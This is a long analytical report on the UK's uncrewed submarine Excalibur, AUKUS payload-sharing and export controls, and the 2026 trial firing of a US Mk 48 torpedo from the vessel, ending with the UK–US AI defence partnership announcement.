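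Precise time matters more when a vessel finds its position from how long a signal took to arrive. A beacon on the seabed could send a pulse at an agreed moment, and Excalibur could work out the distance from the delay without making any noise. A clock error of one millisecond would put that distance out by 1.5 metres. With satellite signals, which travel at the speed of light, an error of one microsecond puts the distance out by 300 metres. A vessel that already knows the exact time needs one satellite fewer for a fix, which may shorten its stay at the surface. The navy also mentioned sonar, secure communications and fire control, the systems that aim and launch weapons.

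The published result is that Tiqker worked reliably through several dives. The navy gave no figures for how well the clock kept time, and did not compare Excalibur's position estimates with and without it. Infleqtion said that benchmarking against high-grade time standards would follow. Other AUKUS clocks, four from Australia and four from the United States, had already undergone similar benchmarking on land at the US Naval Research Laboratory in Washington in June and July 2025. Commander Matthew Steele, who works on future technology for the navy, called the Excalibur trial "a first critical step".

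That summer, the Royal Navy (2025) tested a different quantum sensor, a magnetometer from the University of Sussex, on a survey craft. It measures tiny variations in the Earth's magnetic field, which a vessel can match against a map to find its position. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) lists this method, along with matching seabed terrain or variations in gravity, as a way to correct drift without outside signals.

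The speed of the Tiqker clock trial may matter more to Excalibur's later history than the clock itself. The government said the trial took place six months ahead of schedule, and Commodore Marcus Rose said it demonstrated the ability to develop payloads and fit them to uncrewed vessels rapidly. Tiqker was an easy test of that ability because it stayed on board, whereas releasing a payload can upset the vessel's balance.

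### Handover and the trials programme

The Submarine Delivery Agency formally handed Excalibur over to the Royal Navy in December 2025, and the government announced this on the 11th. Naval Today's *UK's first uncrewed submarine delivered* (2026) followed on 12 January, which is probably why some accounts date the delivery to January. The navy had called the vessel "delivered" since May. In a written answer of 5 December, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Unmanned Marine Systems* (2025), the defence minister Luke Pollard also said the vessel had arrived that year. He added that the ministry had ordered no other XLUUVs since 5 July 2024, the day the Labour government took office.

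Excalibur's home unit is the Fleet Experimentation Squadron, part of the navy's Disruptive Capabilities and Technologies Office. MSubs carries out trials under contract, and the Submarine Delivery Agency's Autonomy Unit, a team of engineers, continues to support the test programme.

The government described two years of extensive sea trials, which Barton takes to mean trials until 2027. MSubs' later trials contract runs beyond that. Phaneuf's evidence to MPs may explain why the programme needs so long. He argued that plentiful energy is no use if a vehicle keeps breaking down, and that engineers only learn what the ocean does to their designs by operating in it constantly. The handover notice linked Excalibur to Atlantic Bastion, the navy's plan to watch and defend the North Atlantic, but the vessel was still experimental.

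On 6 February 2026 the Royal Navy set out the year's AUKUS work on uncrewed systems. The partners planned a shared approach to control software and a test environment for simulating operations. They also intended to develop technology for anti-submarine warfare, seabed warfare and "maritime strike". The Royal Navy did not mention a torpedo in the announcement, but that month a US Navy office approved the plan to fire a Mk 48 from Excalibur.

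## How the allies came to share undersea payloads, 2021 to May 2026

The allies had to agree on the messages that pass between a control station and a vehicle before they could steer Excalibur from Australia. The vessel's engineers also needed details of the American torpedo to fire it from Excalibur, and American law restricts who may receive such details. By February 2026, more than four years after AUKUS began, it had put very little shared equipment into service.

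### Interoperability and interchangeability

Operators in Australia used a laptop to control Excalibur in 2025, and also controlled an Australian counterpart off Western Australia. Air Marshal Tim Jones, who oversees the development of Britain's forces, described this to MPs that December in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). It was an example of interoperability, since each country kept its own equipment. The two vessels came from different builders and only had to accept commands in an agreed form and send back reports that the operators' software could read, so each country could keep the inner workings of its vessel to itself.

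Interchangeability requires one ally's equipment to work in another's platform. The nearest undersea example before 2026 was the Iver, a small drone made by the American company L3Harris. According to Naval News' *UK Royal Navy Completes 2nd Trial of SSN UUV Launch-and-Recovery Capability Development*, the US Navy tested launching and recovering an Iver through the torpedo tube of a Los Angeles-class submarine, and the Royal Navy did the same with an Iver4 on an Astute-class submarine.

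A payload has to match a foreign vessel in several ways to work in it. The vessel's engineers need to know the payload's size, its weight in air and in water, its point of balance, the voltage it runs on, the shape of its plug, and the format and timing of the messages it accepts. For a torpedo, they also need the order of the signals that turn it on, load information about the target, confirm that it is safe to release and release it. A plug that doesn't fit is obvious in the workshop, but signals sent in the wrong order might stop a torpedo from launching or launch it with the wrong settings.

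Some of these details are sensitive. A full list of the settings a torpedo accepts, for instance, would give a reader a good idea of how deep it can go and how it can search. Agreed standards reduce how much allies have to disclose, because a payload maker can design for a standard bay and plug without studying each vessel. For a weapon as old and specialised as the Mk 48, however, someone has to hand over the existing details.

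### The MADFOX firing, 2021

Britain and the United States had already fired an American weapon from an uncrewed British surface vessel. In September 2021, the month the three governments announced AUKUS, the experimental boat MADFOX launched a Switchblade 300, a small guided missile, during the REPMUS exercise off Portugal. The test was part of a separate British and American initiative called Interoperability to Interchangeability, according to Scott's *Switchblade 300 fired from USV as part of US/UK sensor-to-shooter demo*.

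A Puma 3 AE uncrewed aircraft took off from a US Navy transport ship, supplied targeting information for the missile and relayed communications. The partners used four control systems: two from US Navy research centres, one from the UK Ministry of Defence, and one from AeroVironment, the American company that makes both the aircraft and the missile. A new interface based on a NATO standard, STANAG 4586, connected the four systems. It worked at Level 4 of the standard, which lets an operator control another party's aircraft in flight but not launch or recover it.

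Most of the effort therefore went into interoperability. The missile was the interchangeable part, and it was easy to fit. A Switchblade 300 weighs less than 3 kilograms and comes in its own launch tube, so MADFOX probably needed little more than a mounting and a radio link. A Mk 48 torpedo weighs more than 500 times as much. MADFOX also stayed on the surface, where radio works, so its operators avoided the communication delays that affect a submerged vessel.

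### Project Scylla, 2024 to 2025

Excalibur carries payloads, but in Project Scylla, the British programme behind the Iver4 trials, the uncrewed vehicle is itself the payload of a crewed submarine. The Royal Navy wants such drones for reconnaissance, communications and work on the seabed. A spokesperson told Naval News that the first sea trial took place in November 2024 and that the Mediterranean trial, announced by the navy in July 2025, was the second. Jones told MPs that the Mediterranean trial was the first time this had been done. That seems to conflict with the spokesperson's account, and the US Navy was already using a similar drone, the Yellow Moray, operationally aboard USS Delaware.

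Scylla was a national programme within an AUKUS project on undersea robotics, and the Royal Navy credited AUKUS with speeding it up. The trials also had a commercial advantage, because L3Harris could supply the same family of vehicle to both navies and help each fit it. Britain could not simply buy the Mk 48's details from a manufacturer, because the weapon belongs to the US Navy.

### Too much talk, too little equipment

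In 2024 the British government told Parliament that Pillar 2 was making good progress in fields from quantum technology to hypersonic weapons, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. At the hearing in December 2025, the Conservative MP Jesse Norman asked whether Pillar 2 had produced anything that one could recognise as a completed task.

Jones cited the Scylla trial and the remote control of Excalibur. He said the team behind them had told him they would not have got so far without Pillar 2. But he conceded that "we are not scaling these things yet", meaning that successful experiments had not led to equipment in useful numbers.

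Fred Thomas, a Labour MP and former Royal Marine, thought even the Excalibur example showed a failure. The allies had two different vessels from two different companies, he said, and calling it a success that they could just about communicate was "stretching the definition". Australia had recently signed a very large contract with an American company for a vehicle of this kind, apparently Anduril's Ghost Shark, although Britain already had one that worked. Thomas added that two years earlier people had expected more from Pillar 2 than compatible software.

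Jones replied that the partners had never meant to line up identical vehicles "painted the same colour", and that the most advanced cooperation often happens out of sight. He also argued that developing technology together from the start gives each country a stake in the result, which makes the Pentagon less likely to reject it as foreign. This is a reasonable defence, since shared software or a shared sensor can be worth more than a shared hull, but Parliament can check very little of the work if it happens out of sight.

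The contracts Jones listed were small. Ten in AI and autonomy were worth £13 million in total, an average of £1.3 million each, which might pay for a prototype but not a fleet. Another 11 that year went to companies in the Maritime Big Play experiments, about 70% of them British. Ian Roome, a Liberal Democrat MP, said companies in all three countries were spending their own money on guesses because nobody would tell them what AUKUS wanted. In RAND Europe's evidence to the inquiry, *Call for Evidence*, Lucas, Black and Dee (2025) had suggested that governments could draw in more companies by clarifying how Pillar 2 worked and then investing money and political effort in it.

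The defence minister Luke Pollard told the committee that the government had accepted the advice of Sir Stephen Lovegrove, its special representative on AUKUS, to concentrate on a few "signature projects". The choice had to wait for the United States to finish its review of the partnership.

The committee published its report on 28 April 2026, before any such project existed. The committee called progress on Pillar 2 "inadequate" and warned that the work was "rapidly losing credibility". Beyond the Vote's *8th Report* (2026) quotes both passages. Pollard had named Canada, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea as possible partners in some of the work, but the committee wanted any expansion delayed until the original three had something tangible. In the press release for the report, *AUKUS* (2026), the committee also called for visible leadership from the Prime Minister.

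A month later the Defence Secretary, John Healey, largely agreed with the complaint. "For too long with AUKUS, we talked too much and delivered too little," he said in Singapore on 30 May, according to the transcript in the Australian Department of Defence's *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026). He was speaking about the whole partnership, including the nuclear-powered submarines, and said things had changed under the three current governments, including his own, which had been in office for nearly two of the partnership's first five years.

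### The signature project of 30 May 2026

Healey, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Australian Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles announced the first signature project at the Singapore meeting. The three countries would develop payloads for uncrewed underwater vehicles and "enabling systems", which let the vehicles share information and work with other vessels.

This choice avoided the problem that Thomas had raised. The allies had already bought different vehicles, and no country was likely to abandon its own. Those differences would matter less if the allies could move a sensor or weapon from one vehicle to another, although the vehicles would still need compatible space, power and software. The US Department of Defense fact sheet accordingly lists shared standards and common control systems among the project's aims.

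The work has two phases. Each country first develops its own payloads, which the other two then fit to their vehicles. Later, the three design and produce payloads together. This order suits the 2027 deadline, which was only months away, because the first deliveries would almost certainly have to come from work already in progress.

The fact sheet assigns each country a different type of effect in the first phase but does not specify which. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership* emphasises detecting threats to undersea infrastructure and adds that the Royal Navy will be able to integrate American and Australian payloads. Healey also spoke of weapons. The division of labour became clearer only that autumn, when Australia and Britain announced specific payloads.

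Only Britain said how much it would contribute. Healey promised more than £150 million but did not say over how many years. The sum is nearly ten times the price of the contract to design and build Excalibur, but only about 2.5% of the £6 billion he cited at the same meeting for expanding submarine production. Marles spoke of "real money" without giving an amount, and Hegseth did not mention the American share.

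The ministry separately named four winners of a £3 million competition for technology to command undersea systems and help them work together. Three were British: Decision Analysis Services, SEA and A-2i. The fourth, MSI Transducers, is based near Boston in the United States.

The governments also described the 2027 deadline slightly differently. The fact sheet lists delivery as "starting in 2027", while the British ministry expected the first capabilities to be in service by then. A navy can receive a payload long before its crews are ready to use it, so the British promise is harder to keep. Marles promised about as much as the British, saying that the armed forces would have the equipment in their hands the following year.

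The firing did not originate in the signature project. The US Navy had approved the plan to fire a Mk 48 from Excalibur three months before the ministers met. The project's definition of a payload does include "offensive capabilities", which would cover a torpedo.

### Export controls on weapon data

The United States controls exports of military technology through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover technical data as well as hardware. An American engineer who emails a controlled drawing of a torpedo's connector to a colleague in Plymouth is exporting it, and needs a licence unless an exemption applies.

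Britain already had an exemption under an earlier defence trade treaty, but the exemption excluded everything specific to torpedoes. In April 2023 the US Department of State (2023) narrowed that exclusion to a list that includes the warhead, sonar and guidance. The change made some torpedo parts and services eligible for the exemption, but not those that reveal most about how the weapon finds and destroys its target.

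A broader exemption for AUKUS took effect on 1 September 2024. Under the US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), approved organisations in the three countries can exchange military goods, services and technical data without a licence. Classified data qualifies if both sides follow the security rules. The exchange must be within the three countries' territory and below the value at which the department has to notify Congress, and it must not include anything on an Excluded Technology List.

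That list still excludes much of what a country would need to copy a weapon, including manufacturing know-how for the main weapons in the category that covers missiles, bombs and torpedoes. It also excludes design methods and engineering analysis for certain parts used only in classified payloads, or only in classified techniques for making underwater vehicles harder to detect. Some information about how a torpedo connects to its launcher could probably be shared without a licence, because it differs from instructions for building a torpedo, but data that reveals how a classified payload works might need one.

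The exemption does not cover equipment that one government supplies directly to another, for example through the US foreign military sales system, because separate laws govern those transfers. The Mk 48 probably reached Britain through such a transfer. If so, the exemption would have mattered more for drawings, software and advice passing between companies.

By the end of 2025 more than 700 organisations in Britain and Australia had approval to use the licence exemption. The State Department's final rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), published that December, reported on three months of licence requests for the two countries. About 18% concerned items on the excluded list. The department processed these in 16.6 days on average, so for most companies the remaining burden was a few weeks' delay and some paperwork. The department refused a request to relax the restrictions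 on naval vessel technology, despite the requester's warning that the restrictions would disrupt both pillars of AUKUS.

American control also continues after the data reaches Britain. A British company that uses data received under the exemption to build a launch frame can pass the frame to an approved Australian user, but needs American authorisation to send it to Norway.

The United States also tightened its controls on large underwater drones during this period. Another State Department rule, also titled *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), took effect on 15 September 2025, about a year before the Scottish firing. It added uncrewed underwater vehicles above 3,000 pounds (1.36 tonnes) to the list of controlled military equipment if they can operate without human interaction for more than 24 hours or 70 nautical miles. The department chose that weight as the minimum at which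 a vehicle could carry significant weapons, such as torpedoes and naval mines. It was concerned that a buyer could easily convert a large survey vehicle to carry weapons. Excalibur weighs about 14 times the threshold, and a Mk 48 torpedo alone exceeds it.

Small British companies have been slow to use the new exemptions, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of the Defence Committee's report. In Singapore the three ministers promised "expeditious and practical steps" to shorten the list of excluded technologies. Their joint statement, reproduced in the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026), does not give a date for these steps or name any technology they intend to remove.

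## Fitting and firing the Mk 48, early 2026 to 13 September 2026

The US Navy called the firing a "proof-of-concept launch" in a release whose opening Mark (2026) reposted in *U.S. Navy and Royal Navy Successfully Test Fire Torpedo*. A proof of concept shows that something can work, but not that it works reliably or that a navy could use it in a war.

The Department of the Navy Rapid Capabilities Office, which tries to get new equipment to the fleet quickly, approved the work in February 2026 as Project Broadsword. Rafidiarimanda, citing the US Navy, lists the organisations that led it with the office:

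- the Royal Navy
- OPNAV N97, the undersea warfare branch of the US Navy's headquarters staff
- the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the American armed forces
- the US Navy's portfolio manager for robotic and autonomous systems
- the Keyport division of the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Washington State, which tests and maintains torpedoes
- unnamed "industry partners"

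The Royal Navy is the only British body on the list, although the industry partners very probably included Excalibur's builder, MSubs. The American majority makes sense because the US Navy owns the torpedo and knows how to handle and start it safely. Trial Iron seems to be the British name for the work at sea, since it appears in the file name of the Royal Navy photograph in Shephard's report.

Udinmwen (2026), in *US Navy puts its Mk 48 torpedo on British robotic submarine*, refers to a "seven-month test", which is roughly the whole time from approval to firing. Shephard reports that the experiment itself lasted three weeks, so most of that time must have gone on design, manufacture and checks ashore.

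### The Mk 48

The Mk 48 entered American service in 1972, and the US Navy has revised it several times since. It fits a standard 533-millimetre tube and is 5.79 metres long. Recent versions weigh about 1.68 tonnes.

The torpedo's piston engine burns Otto fuel II, a liquid that contains chemically bound oxygen, so the engine needs no air. It drives a pump-jet, a ducted propulsor that is quieter at high speed than an open propeller. The US Navy says only that the torpedo can exceed 28 knots, travel more than 5 miles and operate deeper than 1,200 feet (366 metres). Outside estimates put its top speed nearer 55 knots. Even 28 knots is four times the roughly 7 knots at which Excalibur would cover its stated range.

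A crew can guide the Mk 48 by wire. The torpedo and the submarine both unreel the wire as they move apart, so it lies almost still in the water and is less likely to snap. The wire also lets the crew see what the torpedo's sonar detects. Closer to the target, the torpedo homes by listening for the target's noise or by sending out sound pulses and listening for echoes. It can continue on its own if the wire breaks, and turn and attack again if it misses.

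### Which version Excalibur fired

Shephard identifies the torpedo as a Mk 48 Mod 4, a version from around 1980. Rafidiarimanda, citing the website Navy Lookout, identifies it as a Mod 7, as does Kantor (2026) in *The UK Has Fired The World's Deadliest Torpedo From A Robotic Sub*. The Mod 7 is much more recent, and its sonar uses a wider band of frequencies, which helps it distinguish a submarine from a decoy or from stray echoes in shallow water.

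Downing Street said that the United States and Australia had jointly developed the torpedo, a description that fits only the Mod 7. The Mod 4 is about twice as old as the two countries' torpedo agreement, which NAVSEA reported had reached its 20th anniversary. Szondy gives a weight of 1.7 tonnes, which also fits the Mod 7, because the older versions weigh about 1.56 tonnes. Neither clue is conclusive, because the government and the journalists may have been describing the Mk 48 in general.

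Kantor adds little to the case, since he also wrongly writes that Britain equips its forces with the Mk 48. The torpedo was still more likely a Mod 7. The best argument for Shephard's version is that an older torpedo would have put less sensitive technology at risk on an experimental foreign vessel.

### Carrying and releasing the torpedo

The US Navy, quoted by Barrett, said the trial had "validated the mechanical, electrical, and software integration" of an American weapon with an allied vessel. The mechanical task was to find somewhere to put the torpedo, because Excalibur has no torpedo tubes and its payload bay is too short to hold one.

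The team hung the torpedo under the hull. Udinmwen's article places it "beneath" the vessel, and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Undersea warfare enters a new era*, adds that a skid, or supporting frame, held it there. O'Sullivan's article needs some caution because it appeared on IrishDentist.ie and reads like a machine translation from Italian, with an American admiral's "seamlessly" turned into "safely". But a frame of some kind is the obvious way to hold a torpedo there.

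Because the torpedo hung outside, the engineers did not have to cut into the hull or build a tube, and the release was simpler. A crewed submarine normally pushes a Mk 48 out of its tube with a pulse of water, which takes heavy machinery. A Mk 48 held under a hull sinks away from the vessel once the clamps open, because it is heavier than the water it displaces. A rough calculation from its size and weight suggests it would fall nearly two metres in the first two seconds.

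Naval Today's account of the official statements does not describe the launch method. If clamps released the torpedo, they would have to open together. If the front one opened first, the torpedo would swing nose down and its tail might strike the hull or the propeller. The engine would also have to start at the right moment, because a torpedo that starts too early may hit the frame, and one that starts too late keeps sinking. The torpedo may instead have driven itself forward along a rail, as some torpedoes drive themselves out of a tube.

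When a crane lifts Excalibur with the torpedo attached, the frame's clamps carry the torpedo's full 1.7 tonnes, compared with only about a fifth of that under water. Carrying the torpedo outside also adds drag on the way to the firing point. A Mk 48 has nearly 10 square metres of surface and Excalibur roughly 75, so the torpedo adds about 13% to the area in contact with the water, before counting the frame. O'Sullivan writes more generally that Excalibur would move better with the torpedo inside. The extra drag hardly matters for a short run on a test range, but it would shorten a patrol.

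### How the launch changes Excalibur's buoyancy

Public dimensions allow a closer estimate of how much lighter Excalibur becomes when the torpedo leaves. A cylinder 5.79 metres long and 0.533 metres across has this volume:

π/4 × 0.533² × 5.79 ≈ 1.29 cubic metres

A cubic metre of sea water weighs about 1.025 tonnes, so the cylinder would displace 1.32 tonnes. A real torpedo tapers at the nose and tail, so it displaces somewhat less. The torpedo weighs 1.68 tonnes, at least 0.35 tonnes more than the water it displaces.

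Excalibur loses 0.35 tonnes when it fires the torpedo, which is 1.8% of the 19 tonnes that the Royal Navy gives for its displacement. A 7,400-tonne Astute-class submarine that fires the same torpedo loses about 0.005% of its displacement.

If Excalibur did nothing, the imbalance would push it upwards with a force of about 3,400 newtons. A hull 12 metres long and 2 metres wide, rising flat through the water, would settle at around half a metre per second. From a depth of 50 metres it would surface in under two minutes, just after the torpedo's engine noise had revealed the submarine's position to everyone nearby.

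The vessel can prevent this by taking in about 340 litres of sea water. It can also angle its fins to drive itself down, but their force depends on the square of its speed, so at half the speed they give only a quarter of the force. A vessel that launches slowly to give the torpedo a smooth start can't rely on them much. The engineers could also have made Excalibur 0.175 tonnes too heavy before the launch, so that it would end 0.175 tonnes too light and the fins would have only half as much to correct each time.

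The torpedo's position matters as well as its weight. If its centre hangs one metre forward of Excalibur's balance point, the bow becomes too light and rises when the torpedo leaves. The tilt depends on how far the vessel's centre of gravity is below its centre of buoyancy, the point through which the water pushes up. If that distance is 10 centimetres, which is only an assumption, the vessel would tilt by about 10 degrees. Mounting the torpedo exactly under the balance point avoids most of this tilt, although a torpedo that slides forward along a rail still upsets the balance on its way out.

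These figures are for a Mod 7 with the weight of a war shot. If Shephard is right about the Mod 4, the change in buoyancy would be nearer 0.23 tonnes. An exercise torpedo may also be lighter, since it is easier to recover if it floats at the end of its run. Naval Today's report does not give Excalibur's depth or speed at launch, or describe how the vessel moved afterwards. Those would be some of the trial's most useful results for anyone who wants to arm a vessel of this size.

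### Power, signals and the management system

A torpedo in a submarine's tube gets its electricity through a cable until launch, because the engine that will generate its power has not started. The torpedo uses this electricity to run its computer and motion sensors, report faults and receive its settings. The cable has to come away cleanly at launch.

Excalibur needed an equivalent connection under its hull. A crew can keep a torpedo tube dry until shortly before firing, but a plug under the hull sits in sea water at full pressure from the moment the vessel dives. A small leak could cut the power or corrupt a signal, and nobody aboard could dry the plug and try again. The electricity comes from the batteries that also turn the propeller. They supply direct current, so the engineers would have needed a converter if the torpedo needed alternating current, as many naval weapons do.

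The torpedo must also stay inert while people work around it. Otto fuel is toxic, and an engine that started while Excalibur hung from a crane could kill someone even if the torpedo had no warhead. Designers usually guard against this with several independent locks, at least one of them physical, so that no single fault or mistaken command can start the engine. The firing cable must not bypass those locks, but it must still work when the torpedo is meant to be fired.

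The specialist management system that Shephard mentions took over the work of a weapons console in a crewed submarine. It would have had to:

1. switch the torpedo on and confirm that it was healthy
2. load its settings, such as its depth, its course, how far it should run before searching, and the limits it must not cross
3. pass on Excalibur's own position, heading and speed
4. check that the vessel was steady and at the right depth
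5. carry out the command to fire by opening the clamps and starting the engine in the right order.

The third task makes the torpedo's accuracy depend on Excalibur's navigation. The torpedo starts navigating from the position and heading it receives, so if Excalibur's estimate of its position is 100 metres out, the torpedo's is too. An error of one degree in heading puts the torpedo 175 metres to one side after 10 kilometres. This is a small problem on a test range, because the range can supply Excalibur's position. On a long patrol without satellite signals, the errors would be larger and the torpedo's sonar would have to make up for them.

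Shephard writes that the system could "fire and control" the torpedo. "Control" might mean guiding the torpedo by wire after launch, or only sending it commands before launch. If Excalibur trailed a guidance wire, it had to hold a fairly steady course after firing and keep the wire clear of its four fins and propeller, which would be awkward because the torpedo started from under the hull. A simple test does not need a wire, because engineers can program the torpedo's whole run beforehand.

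According to Allison, the US Navy said the work focused on the interfaces between the weapon and Excalibur. A test of those interfaces can succeed without a target or sonar contact, even if the software that steers Excalibur only holds the vessel level. The word "software" in the US Navy's statement is therefore not evidence that Excalibur chose or tracked a target.

### Three weeks near Kyle of Lochalsh

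BUTEC's torpedo range lies in the Inner Sound, between the island of Raasay and the Applecross peninsula, where the water is more than 300 metres deep in places and sheltered from the Atlantic swell. ASDNews' *Upgraded Spearfish Torpedo Successfully Completes in Water Trial* (2015) says the Ministry of Defence runs the range, though the defence company QinetiQ operates it under a long-term contract. Microphones on the seabed track vessels and torpedoes by timing the arrival of their sounds, which gives engineers a record of a launch that doesn't depend on instruments in the vessel or the torpedo.

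Britain has used these waters for most of the recent trials of Spearfish. A prototype of the upgraded torpedo made its first run at BUTEC in 2015. Five years later, the navy repeatedly sent the torpedo against the frigate HMS Sutherland over four days, according to the Royal Navy's *Navy's new torpedo on cusp of front-line service after trials in Scotland* (2020). In the 2021 trial near Skye, HMS Talent fired at a target vessel before firing the three shots at itself, Naval Technology reported. Defence Today's *Royal Navy successfully tests next-generation Spearfish torpedo* (2024) describes a Vanguard-class submarine, one of the boats that carry Britain's nuclear missiles, firing Spearfish at surface and underwater targets at BUTEC.

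Descriptions of those trials mention targets, and some give the number of shots. The US Navy's account of the Excalibur trial refers to one launch of one torpedo. There may have been rehearsals during the three weeks, perhaps with a dummy of the same shape and weight, but nothing in the navy's wording suggests a second shot. Naval Today's report does not mention a target, identify the person who gave the order to fire, or give that person's location.

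The US Navy dated the firing to 13 September, while the British announcement of Tuesday 22 September placed it "last week". Different calendar conventions are a much simpler explanation for this than a second firing. The 13th was a Sunday, so it belongs to the previous week on an American calendar, where weeks begin on Sunday. Barrett also wrote "last week" in the American *Navy Times*. On a British calendar, where weeks begin on Monday, the phrase is one day out.

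The British government also called the trial a "live firing", although the torpedo had no warhead. The Royal Navy was more careful in its 2020 report on the Sutherland trial, which put even the word "fired" in quotation marks.

### "Seamlessly"

Admiral Caudle of the US Navy called the trial "a historic first for allied undersea warfare". He said it proved the allies could "seamlessly launch" an American heavyweight torpedo from a British vessel, and that this supported their shared vision of "true interchangeability". He added that combining weapons and payloads across allied platforms was increasing their forces' "flexibility, scale, and combat power".

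The firing supports Caudle's argument about interchangeability. A British vessel not designed to carry the Mk 48 fired one from the US Navy's stock. Kantor writes that the Americans had not modified the torpedo. If so, all the adaptation was on the British vessel, and an American submarine could have used the same torpedo.

"Seamlessly" is an odd word for this, though, because the allies needed a special frame, a special management system, a large group of organisations and seven months to launch one torpedo. It would fit better if a British crew could take any Mk 48 from an American store, attach it to any vessel with a standard mount, and fire it without help from Keyport. The trial may have produced some of what this would require, such as a tested set of signals and a design for the mount. Whether these can be reused depends on how specific they are to Excalibur. The next American project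 uses a different vessel, so it should help show whether they can.

The release also claims the trial proved that allied forces can "rapidly achieve weapon interchangeability". Seven months is fast for this kind of work. In 2015 ASDNews described the upgrade of Spearfish, a British torpedo, as a five-year programme. Nine years later the Royal Navy was still testing the upgraded torpedo on another class of submarine, the Vanguard class, which had carried earlier versions for decades. Those tests let the crew practise with the new weapon and checked that it could fire through the submarine's own combat system.

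The comparison gives some idea of what remains for an armed Excalibur, though it isn't quite fair to Spearfish's engineers, who were changing the torpedo itself and preparing it for service. Before relying on such a weapon, a navy would want many more launches, at different depths and speeds and in worse weather, and would want to know what happens when a clamp sticks or a torpedo fails to start. A fast proof of concept is useful because it leaves these questions for later, but it can't show how long answering them will take.

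The claim of "scale" has the least support. The Royal Navy has one Excalibur, which has fired one torpedo as far as the US Navy's account shows.

### Was it a first?

Naval Today reports that Britain claimed the first such launch of any torpedo by either country, while Allison limits the claim to heavyweight torpedoes. The difference matters only if Britain or the United States had already launched a smaller torpedo this way, and neither report mentions such a launch. Allison also reports a joint claim to the first launch of its kind from an "allied" autonomous underwater platform. That could mean the first time either navy's torpedo was fired from the other's uncrewed submarine, a narrower claim that is very likely true.

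Kantor makes a broader claim, calling the firing the first launch of the heavyweight torpedo from an uncrewed vessel, which would include surface vessels. O'Sullivan's introduction says the Americans had already done the same, but the article gives no example, and the claim contradicts the British government's statement about both countries. *Torpedo Fired From Uncrewed Submarine For The First Time By U.S., U.K* (Trevithick, 2026) limits the claim to the two countries in its headline, which is the safest version.

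Britain had already fired an American weapon from an uncrewed vessel in 2021, as Scott reported, but that vessel, MADFOX, was a surface boat.

China may have launched a torpedo from an uncrewed submarine 16 years before Britain did. In 2021 the *South China Morning Post* reported on a paper by researchers at Harbin Engineering University about a test that apparently took place in 2010. According to the newspaper, an uncrewed submarine detected a dummy submarine, tracked it and hit it with an unarmed torpedo, without human guidance. If the account is accurate, the Chinese test was also more ambitious, because the vessel had to find its target. It would rule out any claim to a world first, but would not contradict the British claim.

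Rafidiarimanda cites Ukraine's Sub Sea Baby, an underwater drone that the country's security service said had struck a Russian Kilo-class submarine in the port of Novorossiysk in December 2025. Russia denied that the attack had caused any damage. The Sub Sea Baby blows itself up at the target, so it works more like a slow, long-range torpedo than a submarine that fires one. Excalibur can launch its weapon and return for another. But Ukraine had used its drone with a real warhead against an enemy in a defended harbour nine months before Excalibur launched an exercise torpedo on a test range.

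## The announcement and the UK–US AI partnership, 22 September 2026

### What Downing Street wrote

Downing Street announced the firing at 8.38am on Tuesday 22 September, nine days after it took place and a few hours before Andy Burnham was due to meet Donald Trump for the first time. Ya Libnan's *UK and US make first-ever torpedo test from uncrewed vessel* (2026), apparently a reprint of a France 24 report, dates the announcement to Monday. Reporters probably received the text in advance on the Monday, as Burnham flew to New York.

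The Prime Minister's Office mentioned both the torpedo and the UN General Assembly in its headline. It also opened the main text with the torpedo, but described the trial only after setting out the AI partnership. It called the firing "a major boost for Euro-Atlantic and maritime security" and "a significant breakthrough for Euro-Atlantic security and NATO's undersea advantage". It said the torpedo was designed to sink ships and deep-diving submarines, but did not mention that the one fired had no warhead.

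The claims about security are much stronger than the trial can support. NATO had no more armed vessels at sea on 14 September than on 12 September, and the submarine that fired the torpedo was experimental. The firing may help Britain build an armed uncrewed submarine later, which a government could reasonably celebrate, but the benefit to the North Atlantic depends on decisions that nobody had yet announced. The emphasis on NATO was also a choice, since the trial belonged to AUKUS, whose third member, Australia, is not in NATO and is mainly concerned with the Pacific.

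The US Navy focused more on the engineering than Downing Street did, presenting the trial as a test of the connections between a weapon and a vehicle. The statement from Admiral Daryl Caudle that Allison quotes mentions neither NATO nor AI. Caudle's large claims were about the ability of allied fleets to use one another's weapons. Downing Street was writing for a British public that worries more about Russian submarines than about weapons engineering, and it had a prime ministerial visit to promote.

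Allison reports that the British government also called the firing a major step in developing autonomous undersea strike capabilities. This describes the trial more accurately than the claims about NATO do, although "autonomous" is as vague here as in most official accounts of Excalibur. Shephard also saw a shift beyond surveillance, with allied navies considering large uncrewed submarines for attack.

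### Burnham in New York

Burnham, previously mayor of Manchester, became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026. Just two months later, on 22 September, he had to meet Trump and give his first speech to the General Assembly.

Burnham and Trump had plenty to disagree about at their meeting. According to ABC News' *Andy Burnham seeks common ground with Trump at the UN* (2026), an Associated Press report written beforehand, Burnham wanted Trump to send air-defence missiles to Ukraine and hoped to avoid criticism of Britain's ban on trade with Israeli settlements in the West Bank. Trump had called him "a nice guy" but "unfortunately" a liberal. The successful trial with an American torpedo gave Burnham news on the same day that both governments could welcome.

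In *PM statement to the House of Commons* (2026), Burnham told MPs on 12 October that he and Trump had discussed the Middle East, including British air defence and refuelling for Saudi Arabia. He said he had also raised the Falkland Islands and a proposed ceasefire on energy targets in the war in Ukraine. He may not have listed every topic, so the statement does not show whether the two leaders discussed AI or the torpedo.

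Burnham announced in his speech that evening that the UK was "developing a new AI defence partnership with the United States" to protect critical national infrastructure. Stan (2026) notes in *Burnham says the UK is building an AI defence partnership* that Burnham gave no further detail.

Much of the speech concerned Russia. Burnham promised to build up "hard power and deterrence" without trading escalatory rhetoric with Moscow, according to the official transcript, *PM speech at UNGA* (2026). He put Russian spending on manipulating information at about £1.3 billion a year, warned that AI would multiply the threat, and asked British security chiefs to start work on a National Centre for Information Defence. His programme treated AI as both a danger from hostile states and a means of defence against them.

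It will also be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham confirmed that the leaders' summit would be in Manchester that November. In the Downing Street release, he recalled that Britain had brought the leading economies together during the global financial crisis, and promised the same leadership on AI.

### The British taskforce and the American office

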